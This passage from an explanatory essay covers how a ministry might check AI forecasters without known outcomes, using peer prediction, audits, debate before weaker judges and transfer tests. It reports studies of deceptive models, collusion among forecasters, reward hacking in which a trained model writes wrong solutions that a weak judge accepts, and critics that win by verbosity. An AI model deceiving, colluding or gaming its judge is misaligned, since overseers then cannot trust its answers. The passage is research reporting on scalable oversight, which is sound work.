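If the expert's probability for the target's answer rises from 20% to 50%, the source earns 0.92. If it falls to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Every participant takes each role with every other participant, and its score is its average as a source. The expert can also earn a score under the logarithmic rule, which rewards honest probabilities. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict weaker models' answers, even their mistakes, while a model that doesn't understand it can't help the expert predict a better model's answers.

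Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems. If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest answers from participants and honest probabilities from experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. If their priors differ but come from the same population, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. For yes/no answers, if the two constants that describe how much beliefs vary add up to 1, the second theorem requires about 626 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

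The models in that experiment had 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The expert had 0.135 billion, about a sixtieth as many. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction to score answers to questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

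The scores also separated honest from deceptive answers better when the participants were much larger than the expert. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. According to Qiu and colleagues, this is because an expert that can solve the problem itself learns little from the source's answer. An expert that can't solve it has to rely on that answer, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does more damage.

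The pattern isn't perfectly regular. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert gave the honest version the higher score on 80% of questions, a 3-billion-parameter expert on only 44%, and a 7-billion-parameter expert on 74%.

A separate test measured how well the scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. The participating models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the table shows the correlations.

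| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction does better than direct judging with small experts but worse with large ones, so a ministry that has a capable judge may not need peer prediction. None of the correlations is high enough to show whether a single answer is right. Scores averaged over whole subjects are more informative, with an overall correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. The correlation was about 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

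These results may not carry over to forecasting. All the questions had known answers, which Qiu and colleagues hid from the method and used only to check it. The models also wrote 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, which made up most of what the expert had to predict. A bare forecast of 95% leaves the expert much less to predict. Questions about export bans are also probably more like general knowledge questions, where the method did worst, than mathematics questions.

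### When forecasters share a mistake

All these methods reward reports that are related to other reports. The truth can make reports related, but so can a shared error, and the relation it produces can be stronger.

Suppose several AIs give yes/no answers about the effects of different policies. Each AI's own research is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They have also all read the same think-tank report on each policy, which is right 60% of the time. If the AIs honestly report what their own research shows, any two of them agree on 68% of questions. If they all repeat the think tank, they always agree. If the expert knows which of these the AIs are doing, the score used by Qiu and colleagues would average 0.07 per question for the honest answers and 0.69 for the repeated ones. Training on that score could therefore make the AIs less accurate.

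The AIs wouldn't need to plan this. Models that learned from much the same text may already share false beliefs, so a model that answers honestly can give the same wrong answer as the others. The theorems, which protect against one participant lying alone, don't protect against these shared errors, and Qiu and colleagues leave deliberate collusion as an open problem.

The experiments also varied the number of deceptive participants. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception lowered a participant's score when only one deceived, but raised it once two did. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the scores still favoured honest answers when two participants deceived, but results were mixed when three did. The method also worked when the participants came from three different model families, so it measures more than similarity between copies of one model. However, the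 deceptive models had been told to deceive or had learned to mislead in training. The experiments didn't give every participant the same false belief.

One response is a multi-task design, which scores forecasters across many questions. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that these designs use statistical relationships between reports on similar questions to make empty agreement pay less. A simple version pays two forecasters based on how often their answers match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. Forecasters who always say yes match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. If half the true answers are yes, the AIs that follow their own research earn 0.18, which is their match rate of 0.68 on the same question minus 0.50 on different questions.

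But AIs that repeat the think tank score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 if the think tank also says yes half the time. The design detects forecasters who ignore the question, but not those who share a source whose answers vary from question to question. It also needs many similar questions, and the ministry may have only one about cancelling a grain order.

A more diverse pool would help more. The ministry could use models from developers with different training data, give the models different documents, and include people with local contacts. Once questions resolve, it can measure the remaining overlap by checking how often two forecasters make the same mistake.

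### When only one AI knows

Diversity doesn't solve the opposite problem, in which one AI is right for a reason that nobody else has noticed. That AI's score depends on whether the others have any evidence about the same outcome.

Suppose that, in the analyst example, only the AI has found proof that cancelling the order had no effect. It can work out that 85% of the analysts will have found reassuring evidence, while someone without the proof would expect 65%. If the AI can report the 85% directly, its expected logarithmic penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.42. The AI is rewarded for a discovery nobody else made because the fact it discovered also influenced what the analysts saw.

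Scoring forecasts without the outcome doesn't always reward an AI for using better information. Suppose the AI has learned from an obscure court filing that two bakery chains fixed their prices, while everyone else relied on harvest figures. If the filing doesn't help to predict anyone else's report, peer prediction can't reward the AI for using it. Under reciprocal scoring, the AI may even get a worse score for using it. If the filing justifies a forecast of 95% and the other group's median is 70%, an honest forecast has a squared error of 0.0625 when scored against that median.

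Large teams, which Karger and colleagues suggest as a remedy, don't help when only the AI can find or understand the evidence. A self-resolving market is more likely to help, because later forecasters can read the AI's report before giving their own. If the AI also publishes the filing, its private knowledge becomes public and later forecasters can check it. This works only if those forecasters can tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones.

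### Auditing a hidden sample

The ministry could also use a random audit to pay for better answers to a few of its questions. Forecasters answer every question without knowing which ones an expensive judge will later investigate. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when only some reports are checked. If every forecast has the same chance of an audit, the expected penalty for every possible report shrinks in the same proportion, so forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs about what the judge will conclude. The ministry can offset a low audit rate with larger rewards. For example, auditing 5% of questions with rewards 20 times as large gives the same average incentive as auditing every question. The selection has to stay hidden, because an AI that could recognise the audited questions would have a reason to be accurate only on those.

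An exploratory project tested this idea with human forecasters. An independent researcher picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Europe, for example that British law before the industrial revolution favoured industry more than continental law did. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate of how accurate each claim was. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and earned more the further they beat the group's average forecast. She investigated eight of the claims, chosen at random, over six hours.

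The average forecast of 19 people interested in forecasting predicted the judge's conclusions well, scoring about the same as giving 70% to an event that then happened. The judge's own initial estimates scored about as badly as giving 5% to such an event. A group of online workers did about as badly, although they had less time and didn't know who the judge would be. Most of the 19 forecasters' improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim.

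Using the forecasters did not save money. They cost about 20% more per question than the researcher, and the organisers estimated that they provided 73% as much information for the same cost. An audit saves money only when the judge checks a small share of the questions, and here she checked 80%. She had also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their probabilities removed, before reaching her conclusions, which may have moved her towards their forecasts. She didn't change her mind after seeing the probabilities, and her answers stayed consistent when she revisited them later, but consistency doesn't show that she was right about history.

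An audit rewards forecasters for predicting what the judge will conclude, so the judge's errors carry over into the scores, as with the ministry's analyst who graded forecasts by her own beliefs. The judge can start out as a worse forecaster than the AI, but she needs to end up better informed, perhaps by spending a week on one question, buying private sales data or running a trial in a few towns.

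An audit can require fewer questions than scoring against outcomes. In the earlier example, the ministry needed 784 outcomes to detect a lead of 0.01 Brier points between forecasts that differed by 10 percentage points, because a yes/no outcome is a noisy measure of an event with an even chance. If the judge instead gives probabilities, and these typically fall within 20 points of what was expected beforehand, the number drops to about 125. Judging that many would take 94 hours at 45 minutes each, or well over two years at a week each. Checking more questions would not remove a systematic error by the judge.

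The ministry can test any of these methods on questions that do resolve, and Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert model this way. The ministry could set aside the outcomes of 200 export ban questions, score the forecasters by peer prediction or audit, and check whether the resulting ranking matches their ranking by Brier score. It would have good reason to drop a method if the rankings matched poorly. A close match would be encouraging, but the forecasters might still share a mistake about the price of bread that they don't share about export bans.

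## What a less accurate human judge can still check

Most of the work that people can still do alongside a better AI forecaster is less demanding than that of an auditor who spends a week on one question and has to reach her own conclusion. For example, a ministry analyst may be worse than the AI at forecasting an export ban but still notice that the AI has misread the decree.

| Task | Example | Forecasting skill needed |
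|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Deciding whether "the ban ends" includes a lifting for wheat only | A little, to avoid questions with obvious answers |
| Settling resolutions | Reading the decree on 30 June | None |
| Checking cited facts | Looking up whether parliament sits in June | None |
| Supplying private information | Reporting what a port official said | Little, beyond recognising what might matter |
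| Judging arguments | Deciding whether planned trade talks justify 95% | A lot, once the facts are agreed |

AI already does much of the first two tasks. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch built the question set mentioned earlier. Some AI agents proposed questions, and others rejected any that were ambiguous or hard to settle. About 4% of the remaining questions turned out to have no valid answer, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Outside forecasters who reviewed a sample accepted only about three quarters of the questions. They called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed.

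An expert found four errors in the AI's resolutions. In two of them, the AI should have cancelled the question. The agents tended to trust a search result without checking whether the question allowed that source. Anyone who reads the question's rules can catch this mistake, and the expert took an average of 13 minutes per question.

People don't have to check every resolution. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three language models settled 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi using the same search results. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. These figures imply that the vote was right about 71% of the time on the rest. If the ministry's 20 weekly questions followed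 the same pattern, people would have to settle about 11 of them, which would take a little over two hours.

Checking facts also catches some forecasting errors. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that news can lead a language model to give rumours too much weight, drift from the question's definitions, or overrate recent events. An analyst can catch a rumour by checking its source and a drifting definition by rereading the question. Deciding how much a recent event should count is closer to forecasting.

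### Whether AI help makes people better forecasters

If AI could teach people to forecast well, the ministry would have less need for judges who forecast poorly. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a November 2023 experiment in which 991 people had an AI assistant while they forecast six quantities, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

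| Error on a standardised scale | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both assistants reduced individual forecasters' errors by about a quarter, and the difference between them was not significant. The Bitcoin question distorts the comparison, because it asked about the network's computing power and some people may have given the currency's price instead. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant was clearly better, although Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to exclude it.

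People didn't simply copy the assistants' forecasts. When asked directly, the overconfident assistant gave a worse forecast than the other assistant on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the other assistant. Yet its users had smaller errors than the other assistant's users on three of the six questions.

The last row of the table suggests that the assistant's numbers still strongly influenced people. The overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate than the control group but almost doubled the error of their median forecast. This would happen if many people moved towards the assistant's number, because they would make fewer wild guesses but share the assistant's error. The ministry should therefore be careful about pooling forecasts from people who all used the same AI.

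The experiment can't separate better reasoning from adopted numbers, because nobody recorded a forecast before consulting the assistant. The ministry can do so and measure how far each analyst moves:

$$\text{weight on the AI}=\frac{\text{final forecast}-\text{initial forecast}}{\text{AI's forecast}-\text{initial forecast}}.$$

An analyst who moves from 70% to 90% after seeing the AI's forecast of 95% has given the AI a weight of 0.8. To find out whether she has also learned to reason better, the ministry should test her on new questions without the AI.

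*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot in which 77 people forecast live Polymarket questions, some of them with an AI and some without. Ming sorted those with an AI by how they used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
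| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market | – | 0.035 |

Nine people came close to the market's accuracy, and nine others did worse than they would have by always saying 50%. Ming found that the successful group scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. But people worked in teams of three, so nine forecasters may be only a few independent cases. Ming also assigned the categories after watching how people worked, so the AI conversations may not have caused the differences.

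A separate group of 30 people used an AI that asked questions but didn't give answers. Those who would otherwise have adopted the AI's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. Their counterparts in the main experiment had apparently gained from the AI's number, not from thinking harder. But the questioning AI was a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference.

### Debate before a weaker judge

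People who can't match the AI's forecasts might still be able to choose between two AIs that disagree. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers, a weaker judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that when one AI makes a false claim, the other can expose a flaw in it, even one the judge would never have found alone.

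Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody contradicts it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters were people. They had read a passage, and the judge could see only the parts they quoted. The judge gave a probability on every turn and was scored on the last one. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

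Results were weaker in later experiments where the judge could see all the evidence, so part of the early benefit came from debaters finding passages for the judge. That may still help the ministry, whose AI reads far more than any analyst can.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges, with 507 judges across five experiments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true claim about an unfamiliar technology, and another argued for a false one. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

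This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges and the consultancy group about 80. With so few, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, and the 9-point gap between the groups' final accuracy could easily be random. The debate group also started below 50%, which left it more room to improve. A weighted vote of several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy.

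AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it.

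When debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so the ministry might get most of the benefit by paying for one independent critique of each forecast. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the ministry can easily test both conditions before relying on a critic.

Training is a harder test, because an AI that learns from a judge's decisions can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

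| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's decisions and training on correct answers. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

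### What a debate can settle in a forecast

In all these experiments, each claim or solution was either right or wrong. But two honest debaters can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a forecast should be 95%.

Suppose the AI's case for 95% includes the claim that the neighbour's parliament will vote on the ban in the last week of June. A critic replies that parliament goes into recess on 12 June. The analyst can look up the calendar, and if the critic is right, the AI has to forecast again. The critic might also point out something the AI left out, such as an election in July. The analyst can confirm that the election is real and ask the AI to account for it, even if she doesn't know how much it matters.

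Disagreements about how much weight to give the evidence are harder to judge. Suppose both debaters start from 50% and agree that the neighbour has scheduled trade talks. One thinks such talks are twice as likely if the ban is about to end as if it isn't, which gives 67%. The other thinks they are ten times as likely, which gives 91%. The ministry's threshold of 80% lies between these forecasts, so the judge can't ignore the disagreement.

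The debaters could turn part of it into a question of fact by counting past cases. Suppose there were talks before 16 of 20 bans that ended and 5 of 20 that stayed. The ratio is 3.2, which gives a probability of 76%, and the ministry should keep its grain order. But with only 40 cases, a 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.5 to 7, which gives probabilities from 59% to 88%. The analyst can check the count and whether the cases are comparable, but deciding how far to trust the count takes forecasting skill that she lacks.

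Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent series of reasoning steps may not support its conclusion, which is especially hard to notice before the outcome is known.

No published experiment seems to have had AIs debate open forecasting questions before a weaker human judge. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tests whether deliberation, which has helped teams of human experts, also helps language models forecast. It doesn't test whether a judge can tell which forecaster is right. The closest warning comes from Kota's experiment on settling questions about past events. When the three models could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than that of any model working alone. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers.

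### When the judge is easier to persuade than to inform

A confident AI might talk a human judge out of a correct answer in the same way. The ministry's analyst starts at 70%, so an AI would have to move her forecast by only a little over 10 points to get the grain order cancelled.

Persuasion is useful when the AI is right. Suppose an AI moves the judge's log odds by t when it argues for the truth and by f when it argues against it. If a single consultant argues for the truth a fraction h of the time, the judge's average movement towards the truth is

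$$h\,t-(1-h)\,f.$$

A consultant who is equally persuasive either way helps only if it argues for the truth more than half the time. If it does so less than half the time, being more persuasive makes it more harmful. In a debate, the judge hears both sides, so if their effects add up, the judge moves toward the truth by t − f, the effect of the true side's argument minus the effect of the false side's. If both sides are equally persuasive, these effects cancel and the judge learns nothing, so debate helps only when the truth is easier to argue for.

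Discussion doesn't guarantee that a correct judge will prevail. Carro and colleagues also had groups of identical AI judges discuss their verdicts. A lone correct judge gave up its position more often than a lone incorrect one, even though the correct judges had been more confident. In groups of different models, the lone incorrect judge gave up its position more often.

An AI's explanation can also make people neglect what only they know. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions with an AI's advice. In the second half of the experiment, people also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI didn't have. The rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw only the AI's recommendation, but by only 15.0 points when they also saw its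 full reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning also agreed with the AI more often (81.7% of the time, versus 77.3%). Shortening the reasoning hardly helped.

The loss of about 3 points is modest, and the ministry may avoid some of it if the analyst reads the AI's case only after recording what the port official told her. The case should be a list of claims with sources, alongside a critique of the same length.

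### Conditional and causal questions

The ministry cannot learn from any of this whether an AI with a good record on ordinary questions deserves the same trust on questions that nobody can grade. Alexander reports that in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and sometimes seemed to misunderstand the conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and the Institute is preparing a new test.

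Even a good conditional forecast may not answer a causal question, as the earlier example of mask mandates showed. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists four conditions under which a conditional forecast should match the causal effect: one person or body makes the decision, the AI has the full context, the decision is imminent, and it is hard to reverse.

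An official who can't forecast the price of bread can still check whether the AI has received every relevant document. Suppose the ministry has a confidential report of a good harvest, and the AI doesn't. If the AI has to assume that the ministry will cancel its grain order, it may infer that the harvest is good and forecast cheap bread. That forecast would be reasonable, but it would make cancelling look better than it is. If the AI has read the report, it learns nothing more about the harvest from the decision.

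Alexander describes another approach, which is to ask about many combinations of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes/no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. The method fails if an important condition is missing from the list.

Neither approach shows whether the AI's causal forecasts are accurate, because the ministry will never see what happens under the choice it rejects. In a computer game, researchers can see what happens under each choice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build competing civilisations.

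1. The computer plays the game to turn 60 and produces a report on every civilisation.
2. Forecasters read the report and answer questions about later turns.
3. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game and change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold or making it a republic.
4. The computer continues both versions, and each forecast has an outcome to be scored against.

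In a placebo test, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score hardly changed when a question had conditional wording but no real change in the game (0.165, compared with 0.169). The score rose to 0.360 when the civilisation became a republic. The model was therefore reacting to the change of government and not just to the wording, but this doesn't show that it predicted the effect of the change correctly.

Lee and colleagues suggest grading forecasts of the effect itself by playing each version of the game many times with different random events. Suppose a civilisation's treasury passes some level in 70 of 100 games with the extra gold and 50 of 100 without it. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. An AI that forecast 60% and 40% would be wrong about both chances but right about the effect, which is what a ministry comparing two policies would want to know.

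Skill in the game is only a rough guide to skill elsewhere. Across 30 models, Brier scores in the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The nine models that Lee and colleagues compared most closely scored between 0.220 and 0.313 on yes/no questions, where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The game also has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, while the ministry faces a neighbour that may change its behaviour in response.

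### Records that don't carry over

A good record can mislead even when every question resolves. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models for a range of possible values instead of a single probability, and scored each range by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. More capable models did worse on the longest forecasts in the game Freeciv (a rank correlation of −0.42), although they did better on yes/no questions about the same game (+0.45).

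The problem arises when something such as an epidemic or a housing bubble grows faster and faster, then suddenly stops. More capable models detected the growth and extended it further, so the top of their range was far too high when the growth ended. The same pattern appeared in real data on measles, COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, its forecast mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

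An AI's accuracy on yes-or-no questions like "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?" doesn't show that it can estimate how many cases there might be. When it gives a range for that number, a person with no forecasting skill can help by checking whether the top of the range is possible, for example whether it implies more patients than the country has people.

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and links to Ben Todd's long list of such failures. One of Alexander's own examples is a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

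These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests because one surprise, faster progress than expected, can explain many of them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, by the earlier formula 20 such forecasts are worth about two independent ones. But if AIs had been graded on how closely they matched superforecasters, an AI that correctly expected faster progress would have scored worse than one that agreed with them. The ministry can't correct for such misses by always raising forecasts of growth, since that would make the errors on epidemics and inflation worse.

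### A transfer test

The ministry could use hidden outcomes to check its scoring methods and to test whether a debate or a critique works on a new type of question. The outcomes must be hidden from both the judges and the AIs.

1. Collect questions that resemble the ungraded ones. For the effects of policies, these could be completed field trials whose results are still unpublished. For other questions, use events from after the AIs' training data ends, with news saved before the outcome.
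2. Record the analyst's forecast before she sees any AI's.
3. Apply the method, such as a debate or a single critique, and record her new forecast.
4. In a random half of the cases, have the AI argue for a forecast that it doesn't believe.
5. Reveal the outcomes and score the analyst's forecasts, as well as the AI's honest ones.

Suppose the analyst's Brier score is 0.20 alone and 0.17 after a debate, and the AI's honest forecasts score 0.14. The debate has closed half the gap between her score and the AI's. By the earlier formula, the ministry needs about 350 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03 if the changes in her score have a standard deviation of 0.2.

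Step 4 matters because almost any method looks good when the AI is honest. An analyst who always accepts the AI's number would close the whole accuracy gap in the honest cases, but her forecasts would be as bad as the AI's when it misled her. A useful method improves her forecasts in the honest cases by more than it worsens them in the misleading ones, or at least leads her to reject the false arguments. After the test, the ministry should tell her which arguments were false.

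The ministry should also test each type of question separately. If a debate helps with export bans but not with field trials, its success on export bans is no reason to trust it on the price of bread. Forecasts ten years ahead are the hardest to test this way, because the AI must have no information about the past ten years. An AI trained only on older text might have little in common with the one the ministry uses.
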